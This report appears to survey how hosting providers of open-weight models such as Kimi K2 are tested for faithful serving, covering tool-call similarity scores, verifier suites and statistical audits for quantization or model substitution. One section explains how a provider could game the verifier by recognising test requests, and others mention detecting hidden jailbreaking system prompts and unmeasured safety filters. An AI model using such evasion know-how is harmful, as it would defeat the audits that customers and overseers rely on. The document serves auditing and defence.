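For example, suppose a model receives 4,000 requests. It calls a tool with probability 0.8 on 1,500 of them, with probability 0.3 on another 1,000, and never on the remaining 1,500. Each run makes about 1,200 + 300 = 1,500 calls, and two runs both call a tool on about 960 + 90 = 1,050 requests. This gives an F1 of 0.70, meaning that the second run repeats about 70 per cent of the first run's calls.

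According to EvalScope, Moonshot's rough threshold for accepting a provider is an F1 of 0.73. EvalScope doesn't explain the number, but it makes sense if K2 Thinking repeats only about three in four of its own tool calls. A provider that scores 75 per cent may therefore be running an exact copy of the model, so the score doesn't imply a 25 per cent error rate.

With the probabilities in the example, chance moves the score by about two points either way on 4,000 requests, and by about two and a half on 2,000. A fault that turned one tool call in ten into plain text would lower the expected score from 70.0 to 66.3, which a full run would detect. At one call in twenty, the expected score would be 68.2, and a single run could miss the fault.

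The calculation gives a ceiling only for endpoints that sample the way Moonshot's does. If a provider lowered the temperature so far that the model always took the more probable decision, it would call a tool on all 1,500 requests where the probability of a call is 0.8 and on none of the others. Moonshot's endpoint would call on 1,200 of those, so the F1 would be 2 · 1,200 / (1,500 + 1,500), or 0.80. The provider would score ten points higher than a faithful copy because of the lower temperature. Similarity well above the expected level is therefore a reason to check the provider's sampling settings.

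### Provider results for K2-0905

Moonshot used a different similarity score for its results on K2-0905, the September 2025 version of the model. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a summary of Moonshot's code repository, describes it as based on the Euclidean distance between a provider's totals and Moonshot's. The totals are the numbers of responses that ended normally, ended in a tool call or ended in some other way, and the numbers of invalid and valid calls. If d is the square root of the sum of the five squared differences, the score appears to be

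similarity = 1 − d / 4,000

This formula can be checked with the totals vLLM lists for Moonshot's two endpoints. The totals differ by 20, 15, 5, 0 and 15, so d is √875, or 29.6, and the similarity is 99.26 per cent. SourcePulse gives the same figure for Moonshot's Turbo endpoint.

The table shows SourcePulse's figures for the other providers it names. The last column gives the share of Moonshot's 1,286 tool calls that a provider would have to replace with plain-text answers to get its score, assuming it had no other fault.

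| Provider | Similarity to Moonshot's totals | Equivalent loss of tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| NovitaAI | 92.87% | 13% |
| Groq | 89.39% | 19% |
| Fireworks | 88.83% | 20% |
| Nebius | 70.49% | 53% |
| Chutes | 49.12% | 91% |
| AtlasCloud | 48.93% | 92% |

The scores overstate how well the endpoints worked, because most requests in the set need no tool and an endpoint that never called one would still score 44 per cent. Chutes and AtlasCloud scored only about five points above that, so their endpoints were probably close to useless for agents when Moonshot tested them. Missing tool calls could explain these scores, but so could about 1,400 requests failing outright, and either problem is serious for an agent.

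These figures are not comparable with the F1 threshold of 73 per cent. Nebius's 70.49 could mean that half the tool calls were missing, even though it is close to that threshold. The older score also ignores which requests led to a call, so two endpoints could each make 1,286 valid calls on entirely different requests and get a similarity of 100 per cent with an F1 of zero. SourcePulse's figures are second-hand. The Turbo result agrees with vLLM's totals, but that doesn't confirm the figures for the other providers.

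In a blog post from late 2025, Chaudhary reports that Moonshot had just updated its results for K2 and K2 Thinking. Some providers were comparable to Moonshot's endpoint, but others were still far behind. He recalls earlier similarity scores of around 50 per cent, which fits SourcePulse's two lowest figures, and suspects that Moonshot's publicity was partly responsible for the improvement. That may be true, but Moonshot had also corrected the template it distributed with the weights, which would have helped any provider that updated its copy.

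### How providers and marketplaces responded

Customers of Groq, which runs models on its own chips, complained about errors when K2-0905 called tools. In a Groq forum thread, *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, a staff member said that the company had changed its parser to detect more of the model's failed attempts, so that the customer's program would receive an error message and could try again. Groq also planned to add constrained decoding, the method behind Moonshot's Enforcer, within a couple of months. The parser change exposes failures but doesn't prevent them, so it could help customers while leaving Groq's totals in Moonshot's test much the same.

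Fireworks AI, another provider, says that quality problems tend to arise between the model and the software around it. *The Benchmark Gap*, by Fireworks, describes how the company looks for differences between the chat template on Hugging Face and the one behind the developer's endpoint. It also tests tool calls in long conversations, with and without streaming (sending the answer piece by piece), and compares its numerical results with a reference. These checks cover the same kinds of fault that made Kimi K2 fail on vLLM, but this is Fireworks' own account of its quality control.

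OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to many providers, announced on 21 October that it would offer "exacto" endpoints, which send requests only to providers with measurably better results in tool use (Clark 2025, *Provider Variance*). According to Chaudhary, a provider had to rank near the top for accurate tool calls, use tools about as often as other providers, and not be one that many customers had chosen to avoid. The first models included Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b and a DeepSeek V3.1 model.

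OpenRouter later changed Exacto from a fixed group of providers to a ranking of them. According to OpenRouter's *Exacto Variant*, the ranking now applies automatically to requests that involve tools, and providers with little data rank below established ones. Asking for the lowest price or highest speed overrides the ranking, so customers who sort by price may get a provider that OpenRouter would otherwise rank low for tool use.

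### The Kimi Vendor Verifier of April 2026

Moonshot widened its test when it released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores after the release of K2 Thinking, and that many came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot first changed its own endpoint, which now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons. The endpoint also checks that the user's program correctly returns the model's earlier reasoning with the next request.

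Other differences remained. On one public benchmark, Moonshot saw a large gap between its own endpoint and a third party's, and it found such differences to be widespread when it tested various providers. The company worried that customers would mistake hosting faults for weaknesses in the model. Its new test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, has six checks, each for a different kind of fault. The last column gives the scores of Moonshot's own endpoint.

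| Check | What it tests | Fault it can reveal | Moonshot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the endpoint enforces the required settings | Wrong sampling settings | – |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, in about five minutes | Broken image input | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about many kinds of image | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Very long mathematical answers | Cache errors and damage from quantization | 98.4 |
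| K2VV ToolCall | The tool-use test described above | Missing, unnecessary or malformed calls | – |
| SWE-Bench | Complete programming tasks done by an agent | Faults that appear over a whole task | – |

A provider must pass the pre-verification before moving on to the benchmarks. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes the procedure, which sends 55 tiny requests, grouped by how the endpoint switches reasoning on and off. In each group, one request sets no parameters, five each set one parameter to its required value, and five each set one to a wrong value. The parameters are temperature, top-p, two penalties for repetition and the number of answers per request. A compliant endpoint accepts every required value and rejects every wrong one with an error. Timeouts and server crashes don't count as rejections, so they can't help a provider pass.

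Passing shows that the endpoint rejects a temperature of 0.6, for example, but not that the model behind it runs at 1.0. Enforcing a temperature of 1.0 also prevents testers from always taking the most probable token, as many comparisons between serving programs do, including those by Pape and colleagues.

AIME 2025 is the check that most directly tests long outputs, which short tests of quantized models rarely cover. Moonshot allows up to 98,304 tokens per answer and averages the results of 32 answers to each of the 30 problems, or 960 answers in total. At an average of 98.4 per cent, two runs of an identical deployment would typically differ by about half a point, so a provider that scored 95 would very probably have a real fault. But a model that solves nearly every problem could get slightly worse and still answer almost all of them correctly.

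Running the full sequence took Moonshot about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, or 240 GPU-hours. That is practical for a provider about to launch a trillion-parameter model but not for a customer who wants to check an endpoint every week. Moonshot says it is looking for lighter agent tests. It did not release the SWE-Bench check, the one of the six closest to how people program with Kimi, because the check needs a separate sandbox (an isolated environment for running code).

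The company also promised to maintain a public leaderboard of providers' results, but it does not appear to have published one by October 2026, either for K2.6 or for its successor, Kimi K3. It has kept its promise to let providers test models before release. On 22 July 2026, before Moonshot released the K3 weights, vLLM (2026) reported that partners approved by Moonshot and vLLM's own team were already checking their K3 deployments, using the same code that vLLM was preparing to publish.

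Early access matters more for K3 than for earlier models because K3 replaces most of its ordinary attention, the mechanism by which a model refers back to earlier text, with a new form that makes conventional prefix caching difficult. Moonshot itself wrote the caching code for vLLM. Testing before release can prevent faults like those in K2's template, but it gives customers no results to compare. DeepInfra, which sells access to K3, says more than 15 providers offer it on OpenRouter. Customers can compare them on tool use using OpenRouter's ranking or by running the verifier themselves.

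### Accuracy across 19 endpoints for one model

Moonshot's tests cover only its own models. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) is a continuing benchmark of 78 endpoints from 33 providers. In May 2026 it compared 19 endpoints that served OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the lowest and highest value for each measure. The quality score combines tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming, instruction following, long documents and tool use.

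| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined quality score | 73.8 | 78.6 | 4.8 points |
| AIME 2025 | 41.5% | 51.0% | 9.5 points |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 80.5% | 86.2% | 5.7 points |
| Output speed, tokens per second | 248 | 2,988 | 12 times |
| Typical wait for the first token | 0.18 s | 0.36 s | 2 times |
| Wait exceeded by one request in 100 | 0.42 s | 1.20 s | 2.9 times |
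| Price per million tokens | $0.20 | $0.65 | 3.3 times |
| Longest input handled reliably, in tokens | 90,000 | 130,000 | 1.4 times |

With a margin of five points, the combined quality score carries over between any two of these endpoints. The programming score narrowly fails to carry over, and the AIME score clearly fails. A customer who compared providers by the combined score alone would miss the gap in mathematics, because combining it with tests on which the endpoints agree makes it look smaller.

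Gao and colleagues trace the gap to six endpoints whose names contain labels such as "FP8", "Turbo" or "Fast". On average, these scored 5.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 9.0 points lower on AIME 2025 than the reference endpoint. The other 13, labeled BF16, matched the reference on both. They also compared the endpoints without scoring any answers, using the probabilities each gave to tokens on 1,024 fixed prompts. On a scale where 100 means no difference from the reference, the BF16 endpoints averaged 99.7 and the other six averaged 92.1.

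The paper presents this as a way to detect undisclosed quantization. But the providers themselves had labeled the endpoints that stood out, so the experiment shows that the method can recognise a disclosed difference. It may well work on undisclosed ones too, although the paper doesn't identify any provider that had hidden such a change.

It is also uncertain whether 8-bit rounding caused the loss. OpenAI released most of the weights of gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, so converting them to FP8, which has finer steps, should change them very little. Earlier comparisons found that FP8 copies of Llama 3.1 lost practically nothing. The endpoints sold as faster may also have rounded their intermediate results more coarsely, cut reasoning short or used other shortcuts. In Gao and colleagues' data, these six endpoints gave customers worse answers in mathematics, but we can't tell from an endpoint's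 label which part of its setup was responsible.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The text gives the largest AIME gap as 12.5 points, but the table gives 9.5, and an appendix that should list the 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b lists 24. The researchers also had no OpenAI endpoint to compare against, so they used Cerebras's as the reference. An endpoint that differed from OpenAI's intended setup in the same way as Cerebras's would therefore look faithful.

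### Speed, price and context length

The endpoints differ far more in speed and price than in accuracy, and you can't tell from speed or price which one gives better answers. Cerebras, whose endpoint was the accuracy reference, was also the fastest of the 19, at 2,988 tokens per second. Its chips are built to run models quickly, so its speed doesn't necessarily come from rounding.

A small comparison of Kimi K2 providers by 16x Eval found a similar spread. On a writing task, Groq generated 170 to 230 tokens per second, Novita 11 to 70, and Moonshot's own endpoint about 10. 16x Eval's suggestion that Moonshot was slow because it cared more about quality is a guess, since a busy service or older hardware would look the same to a customer.

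Li and colleagues collected much more data on these practical differences from October to December 2025, using requests that passed through AI Ping, a service that routes traffic to Chinese and other providers. Most listed prices for popular models were within 5 per cent of the developer's own, so customers could learn little about a provider from its price. Speed varied widely, and the developers' endpoints were not always the fastest. For several models, the wait for the first token was shorter in the last week of measurement than in the first, so a comparison of providers can go out of date even when the model stays the same.

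Unlike a slower response, a shorter context length makes some tasks impossible. If a provider accepts 64,000 tokens, a customer can't use that endpoint for a 100,000-token contract. Moonshot's tool-use test would not reveal such a limit, because the longest request in its public set has 36,436 characters, while OpenRouter offers K3 with a context of a million tokens.

Providers also differ in which interfaces they support, so some applications can't use some providers at all. Li and colleagues tested 18 providers and found that, on average, 12.2 supported each model through an OpenAI-compatible interface, but only 3.6 through an Anthropic-compatible one, which some programming tools require.

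Some endpoints also returned a success status code for failed requests, with an empty response or an error message. A test that relied on the code could record such a failure as a decision not to call a tool. The customer would see a model that uses tools too rarely, and the provider might see nothing wrong in its logs.

Performance varied while prices barely did, so choosing a provider separately for each request could be worthwhile. Li and colleagues estimate that routing about 1.5 million Qwen3-32B requests this way cut the cost by 37.8 per cent, from 7,355 to 4,577 yuan. For DeepSeek-V3.2, routing raised the average speed by about 90 per cent compared with using DeepSeek directly. They did not measure answer quality or check that the providers ran the same weights, so a customer who followed the cheapest or fastest route could have lost some accuracy without knowing it, as customers of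 the "Turbo" endpoints in *Token Arena* did.

### Conflicts of interest and prepared providers

Most of the organisations that compare providers also sell something in the same market. Moonshot ranks endpoints that compete with its own, and its newsletter recommends the Moonshot endpoint, citing an evaluation by Andon Labs as independent confirmation that it is much better for tool calls. Several of the researchers in Li et al. work for the company behind AI Ping, a conflict they declare. OpenRouter makes its money by routing requests.

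Moonshot's position also affects the test, because it chose the requests, recorded the reference answers and set the threshold. Its record of zero invalid calls depends partly on the Enforcer. But Moonshot has an interest in other providers running Kimi well, because users blame the model when an endpoint fails, and its engineers helped repair vLLM, which its competitors use.

The code and half of the tool-use requests are public, so providers can repeat that part of the comparison. Schema accuracy needs no reference endpoint, since it only measures whether each call fits the tool's description. Trigger similarity treats Moonshot's decisions as correct, so a provider whose endpoint made better decisions about when to search would score lower.

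Publishing the requests makes cheating easier. The public set includes Moonshot's recorded decision for each request, which a provider could store and reproduce, but its F1 would then be suspiciously close to 100 per cent, when a faithful copy gets about 73. A more careful provider could recognise the test requests and send them to a better deployment than the one its customers use. Requests from the settings check would be especially easy to recognise, since all 55 contain the same short message. Moonshot could look for cheating by comparing a provider's scores on the public and unpublished halves of the tool-use set, but this would miss a provider that recognised Moonshot's account instead of the requests.

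*Token Arena* is partly protected against this because Gao and colleagues change its prompts daily, send them from several regions and don't identify the traffic as a test. OpenRouter can judge providers by customers' real requests, which a provider can't easily treat as a test. But these requests differ between providers, so a provider that receives harder tasks may look worse. The verifier avoids that problem by sending every provider the same requests. Preparation alone couldn't easily explain good results on both the verifier and OpenRouter's measure.

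None of these comparisons measures safeguards. The six checks in the Kimi Vendor Verifier cover settings, images, mathematics, tools and programming, and none is designed to measure refusals. The software released with *Token Arena* includes probes for differences in refusals and for instructions hidden in text, but the paper's tables include no results for either. A provider could match Moonshot's endpoint on all six checks while adding or omitting a filter, and DeepSeek's tests of R1 with and without its filter show how much that can matter.

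A tester could easily adapt the verifier's design to measure refusals. They would send the same harmful requests to every endpoint, count how often each one refuses, and compare the differences between endpoints with the difference between two runs of the reference deployment. The provider results for Kimi K2 don't include this comparison, so a customer can't learn from them whether an endpoint that calls tools correctly also refuses the requests that Moonshot's endpoint refuses.

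## Testing from outside whether a provider serves the model it names

Moonshot can compare other providers with its own endpoint because it knows what that endpoint runs. An outside auditor, such as a customer or a researcher, sees only the text an endpoint returns and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. If the model's weights are public, the auditor can also run it themselves and collect reference answers to the same prompts.

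As before, P(y|x) and Q(y|x) are the probabilities that two versions, here the published weights and the endpoint, give answer y to prompt x. The auditor starts from the null hypothesis that

P(y|x) = Q(y|x) for every prompt x in the test

and looks for evidence against it. A test turns the two sets of answers into a single number and flags the endpoint if that number passes a threshold. The false-alarm rate is how often the test flags an endpoint that does run the published model, and auditors usually choose a threshold that should keep it at 5 per cent. Power is how often the test flags an endpoint that runs something else.

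Some obvious checks can barely detect quantization. Cai and colleagues compared several kinds of check in April 2025. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites their findings that asking a model for its name doesn't reveal a change of size, version or precision, and that a classifier trained to recognise models by their writing doesn't detect quantization. The first finding is unsurprising because a distilled Qwen or Llama model may introduce itself as DeepSeek-R1. Statistical tests on the answers did better but failed against some ways of disguising a substitution. Cai and colleagues considered token probabilities stronger evidence where an endpoint returns them.

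### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how far apart the two sets of answers are with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a function k(y, y′) that scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The version that worked best counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. Then

MMD = (average k between two reference answers) + (average k between two endpoint answers) − 2 · (average k between a reference answer and an endpoint answer)

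Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two endpoint answers at 14, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer at 11. Before any rescaling, the MMD is 12 + 14 − 22 = 4. If both sets came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero. To set a threshold, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times, recomputing the MMD each time to see how large it gets by chance.

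The position count misses some differences. If the reference writes "red car" and "blue bus" equally often, and the endpoint writes "red bus" and "blue car" equally often, each position has the same mix of words in both sets, so the MMD is zero.

Gao and colleagues tested this on models they had altered themselves. Each test used 250 continuations from each version, ten for each of 25 Wikipedia passages, and each up to 50 tokens long. The table shows how often the test flagged each rounded copy, and how often it flagged the original when compared with itself.

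| Model | 4-bit (NF4) | 8-bit | Original (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test almost always detects 4-bit Llama copies. For Gemma 2 9B, it flags the 8-bit copy as often as the original, so a pass is no evidence that a provider is serving the original rather than the 8-bit copy. It detects 8-bit copies most easily for the 70-billion-parameter models, but larger models seem to lose less of their safety training to rounding, so the test may be most sensitive where rounding does the least harm.

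Endpoints usually return text rather than tokens, which makes the comparison harder. Comparing characters instead of tokens reduced the test's power to detect the 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B from 93 to 38 per cent. Using 1,250 answers instead of 250 raised it to 100 per cent.

### What the test found at commercial providers

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 endpoints from nine providers, covering four Llama models. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit copies of Meta's weights as legitimate and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. The test flagged 11 of the 31: all four endpoints at Amazon, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

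The test can flag an endpoint without showing what the provider changed. Perplexity's answers to the same prompt were more alike than the reference answers, possibly because of a lower temperature. In a separate check, the test distinguished a temperature of 0.5 from 1.0 every time, so a flag can result from a different sampling setting rather than a different model. The researchers requested a temperature of 1 from every endpoint but could not see whether providers applied it.

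A pass is also weak evidence. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, and its endpoints passed every test. The same procedure flagged the researchers' own 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B in only 12 per cent of simulated audits. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which the paper declares, along with a statement that no audited provider saw the results before publication.)

The auditor also needs a reference to compare against, and the largest models are expensive to run. Gao and colleagues could not run the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so they could only compare its providers with one another. R1 and Kimi K2 are larger still, and few customers can run either.

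### Ranking each answer

For each of 100 prompts, Zhu and colleagues collect one answer from the endpoint and 100 from a reference model, which they run locally from the published weights. They score each answer by its average log-rank. They find each token's rank among the reference model's candidates, from most to least probable, take the logarithm, and average over the answer. An answer made of the reference model's most probable tokens gets a low score.

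They then find where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 reference answers:

rᵢ = (reference answers with a lower score + U · reference answers with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 30 reference answers score lower and none ties, rᵢ is 0.30. When the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the 100 values of r spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test measures departures from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

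ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]², summed over i = 1 to n

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. With 100 prompts, the smallest value should be near 0.005, the next near 0.015, and so on. If the endpoint's copy tends to choose tokens that the reference model ranks low, the values cluster near 1 and ω² grows.

A provider can save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper copy of the model. The researchers therefore measured each test's power, meaning how often it detects substitution, at every share of substituted requests from 0 to 100 per cent and averaged the results. A test that detects substitution no more often than it raises false alarms scores about 5 per cent on this measure. Both tests below used 100 requests to the endpoint.

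| Copy served | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 4.3% |

The rank test works better than the other test at 4 bits, but neither is useful at 8 bits. Both detect a hidden jailbreaking system prompt much more easily than they detect quantization. Across three such prompts and two models, the rank test averaged 86 to 90 per cent, even though the test questions were ordinary user requests.

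False alarms exceeded 5 per cent when the hardware changed. In comparisons of each model with the same model on a different type of GPU, the rank test flagged the model 6 to 9 per cent of the time and MMD flagged it 8 to 14 per cent of the time. These tests also detect the small arithmetic differences between GPUs, which can alter a reasoning model's scores.

### Allowing for honest differences between providers

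Both tests flag any departure from one reference setup, but honest providers use different temperatures, penalties and system prompts. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the older tests to tolerate 16 to 18 legitimate setups. The rank test and MMD then had no power to detect a provider that swapped the model on 10 per cent of 200 requests.

Their own method scores each answer by how surprising it is to the claimed model. The surprise of a token is sₜ = −log p, where p is the probability the claimed model gives it, so a token with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. At each position the model also has an expected surprise Hₜ and a variance σₜ². The score for an answer is

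z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²), summed over the tokens t

An answer from an honest provider should have a z near 0. The auditor first finds the temperature that brings the batch's total score closest to zero, then counts the answers with z above 3. Adjusting the temperature removes most differences in settings, because these usually shift all the answers together, but a substitute model still produces some answers that are odd at any temperature. To set the threshold for the count, the auditor runs the same procedure on every legitimate setup and takes the most tolerant result. For short answers from the Qwen model, an endpoint passes if no more than seven of 200 answers have z above 3.

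The test's false-alarm rate did not exceed 6.9 per cent on any of the 26 endpoints that appeared honest. The researchers judged honesty from the providers' own descriptions and a short check of the temperature setting, so they can't rule out a dishonest endpoint among them. With 200 requests, the test detected a 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and answer length. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same Qwen model. The test almost never detected long substitute answers from the developer's own platform, even when they made up a quarter of the total.

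This method tolerates rounding by design, because it counts 8-bit copies as legitimate setups. It flagged the three 4-bit Qwen endpoints in at most 0.3 per cent of audits. On long answers, it flagged the five 4-bit Gemma endpoints in between 2 and 53 per cent. Mei and colleagues also found that it flagged the developer's own Qwen endpoint in 27 per cent of short-answer audits unless the legitimate setups included repetition penalties. An auditor therefore has to decide which changes are legitimate before running any test. For 4-bit copies, that depends on whether the customer cares about the name of the model or its exact behaviour.

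Other tests from 2026 target relays, services that resell access to many models through one interface. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which the official endpoint answers consistently and a cheaper model may answer differently. The test needs no published weights, so it also works for closed models. It caught all 155 substitutions the researchers tried and raised no alarm when each of 16 endpoints was compared with itself. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates which substitute the relay uses and for what share of requests, by comparing the relay's answers with those of trusted endpoints for the candidate models.

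*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a simple formula for the number of requests such an audit needs. If a relay substitutes a share ε of requests, and a substituted answer gives itself away with probability q, then one request exposes the relay with probability ε · q. The chance that m requests all miss it is about e^(−εqm). To keep that chance below δ, the auditor needs

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε · q)

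If a relay substitutes another model on 10 per cent of requests, and each substituted answer has a 30 per cent chance of being detected, an auditor needs to send about 100 requests to keep the risk of missing the substitution to 5 per cent. When a 4-bit copy replaced a 16-bit model, the chance of detecting a substituted answer varied with the model and the type of question, so no single number of requests suits every audit.

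### Token probabilities and tied tokens

Some endpoints return the log-probabilities of their top candidates for each token, which carry much more information than the chosen token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that asks for a single token many times, from two endpoints or from one endpoint at two different times. It averages each candidate's log-probability and calculates

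D = the average, over the candidate tokens t, of |mean log p₁(t) − mean log p₂(t)|

then shuffles the samples to see how large D gets by chance. *Token Arena* used a similar kind of evidence to separate the BF16 endpoints from the faster ones. However, only a fraction of public endpoints return log-probabilities.

One log-probability per token can be enough to tell whether a model descends from a known one. Kim and Lee tested this on 182 model variants in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* Their method separated descendants of a known model from other models in the same family with an AUROC of 0.85 to 1.00. (AUROC is the chance that a true descendant scores higher than a non-descendant, so 0.5 is guessing.) The method could not tell which descendant an endpoint served, so it could recognize a copy with altered safeguards as a relative of the original without detecting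 what had changed.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the researchers behind log-probability tracking, describes a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. It uses prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature T, two tokens whose scores differ by g have probabilities in the ratio e^(g/T). If a change in the model opens a gap of 0.05 between tied tokens, the favoured token's probability at temperature 1 rises from 50 to 51 per cent, which would take thousands of requests to notice. At temperature 0.01, it rises from 50 to 99.3 per cent, which a few requests can reveal.

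Finding such prompts is cheap. The researchers sent short random inputs three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one on 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints. Each later check needs five prompts with three answers each, and hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. On small models that had been deliberately changed, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9, compared with 0.61 for MMD at the same cost.

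The method detects changes since the last check without using the published weights, so it can't show whether the endpoint ever matched them. It is still useful for checking whether an earlier evaluation of an endpoint is out of date. Over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues saw lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. One occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one, according to its public changelog. To anyone who hadn't read the changelog, a test result for the old model would still have seemed to describe the endpoint.

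### How many prompts a comparison needs

Someone who cares about a particular result, such as the refusal rate, can measure it directly on both versions. Suppose the flagship refuses a share p₁ of harmful requests and the version in use refuses p₂. To detect the difference with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 80 per cent power, a tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

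prompts for each version. The two constants come from the normal distribution, the first from the false-alarm rate and the second from the power. For refusal rates of 90 and 80 per cent, n is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200.

Showing that two versions are the same takes many more. No finite test can show that two rates are exactly equal, only that they differ by less than a margin δ. The usual method runs two tests, one to rule out a fall larger than δ and the other to rule out a rise larger than δ. If both true rates are p, it needs about

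n = (1.645 + 1.28)² · 2p(1 − p) / δ²

If both rates are 90 per cent and the margin is two points, this is 8.56 × 0.18 / 0.0004, or about 3,900 prompts per version.

| What the tester wants to establish | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| A fall from 90% to 78%, the size of the smallest loss among Kadadekar's hidden dangers | 140 |
| A fall from 90% to 80% | 200 |
| A fall from 90% to 87% | 1,800 |
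| Two 90% rates are within 5 points of each other | 620 |
| A 90% rate has not fallen by more than 2 points | 2,800 |
| Two 90% rates are within 2 points of each other | 3,900 |

The figures in the last three rows assume that the two versions are identical. If the version in use refuses 1 point less often, showing that it is within 2 points of the other takes more than 11,000 prompts. As with capability scores, comparing the two versions prompt by prompt takes fewer prompts. If only 4 per cent of decisions differ, and equally often in each direction, about 860 prompts are enough for the two-point margin.

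A small comparison that finds no significant difference does not show that two versions are equivalent, though testers often conclude that it does. Suppose the flagship refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and a quantized copy refuses 84. The 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 3. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but the data are also consistent with a 15-point loss. A test with 100 requests per version would miss a real fall from 90 to 80 per cent about half the time. Reporting the interval is therefore more useful than reporting only whether the difference is significant, because readers can check whether the interval fits inside a margin that matters to them.

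If a rare failure occurs with probability r on each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives r ≈ 3/n, so a version with no failures in 300 trials could still fail up to about 1 per cent of the time. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, a tester would need 30,000 trials without a failure. *KBF* raised no false alarms on 16 honest endpoints, which by the same calculation is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 17 per cent.

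### Differences that do not matter

With enough answers, a statistical test will detect almost any difference, including harmless ones. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral endpoint at Hugging Face, MMD flagged it every time. The endpoint was leaving out the space at the beginning of each answer, which moved every character by one position. Once the researchers restored the space, MMD flagged the endpoint 21 per cent of the time.

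Gao and colleagues compared their distances with scores on the HumanEval programming problems. Distance explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how much two endpoints' scores differed. The table shows four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and the reference.

| Copy of Llama 3.1 8B | Flagged on the programming prompts? | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit reference | – | 67% |
| Azure | No | 72% |
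| Fireworks | Yes | 68% |
| Groq | Yes | 26% |
| Perplexity | Yes | 6% |

The test flagged Fireworks and Groq almost equally often, although Fireworks matched the reference's score and Groq scored 41 points lower. The researchers' own 16-bit copy, which they treated as legitimate, scored 39 per cent, 28 points below the reference. Rounding to 16 bits shouldn't lower the score that much, and the paper does not explain the gap. The audit used only 20 programming problems, so these scores are rough.

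When a test flags an endpoint, it is best to run the evaluation again on that endpoint. Failing to flag an endpoint that differs is a more serious error for safeguards, because an endpoint can match the reference on ordinary prompts and still differ on harmful ones. A test that uses Wikipedia passages, for example, would miss a filter like DeepSeek's, which acts only when a request contains certain keywords.

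The auditor can avoid both problems by choosing a similarity function that measures only what matters. Let k(y, y′) be 1 if both answers are refusals and 0 otherwise. If the reference refuses a prompt with probability p and the endpoint with probability q, the MMD for that prompt is

p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)²

which is zero exactly when the two refuse equally often. Missing spaces and changes of style no longer affect it. The auditor gives up the ability to notice anything else, and needs prompts that a model might refuse.

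### Proof that does not rely on answers

A dishonest provider may treat test queries differently from customers' requests, and no test of answers can fully rule this out. Some other methods check the files, the machine or the calculation instead.

Someone who downloads a model needs only a file hash to confirm that they have the right file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one bit of the file changes the string. Hugging Face displays this string for each large file it stores, so anyone can calculate it for their own copy and compare. The check takes about as long as reading the file, which would be about five minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking's 594 gigabytes at two gigabytes per second.

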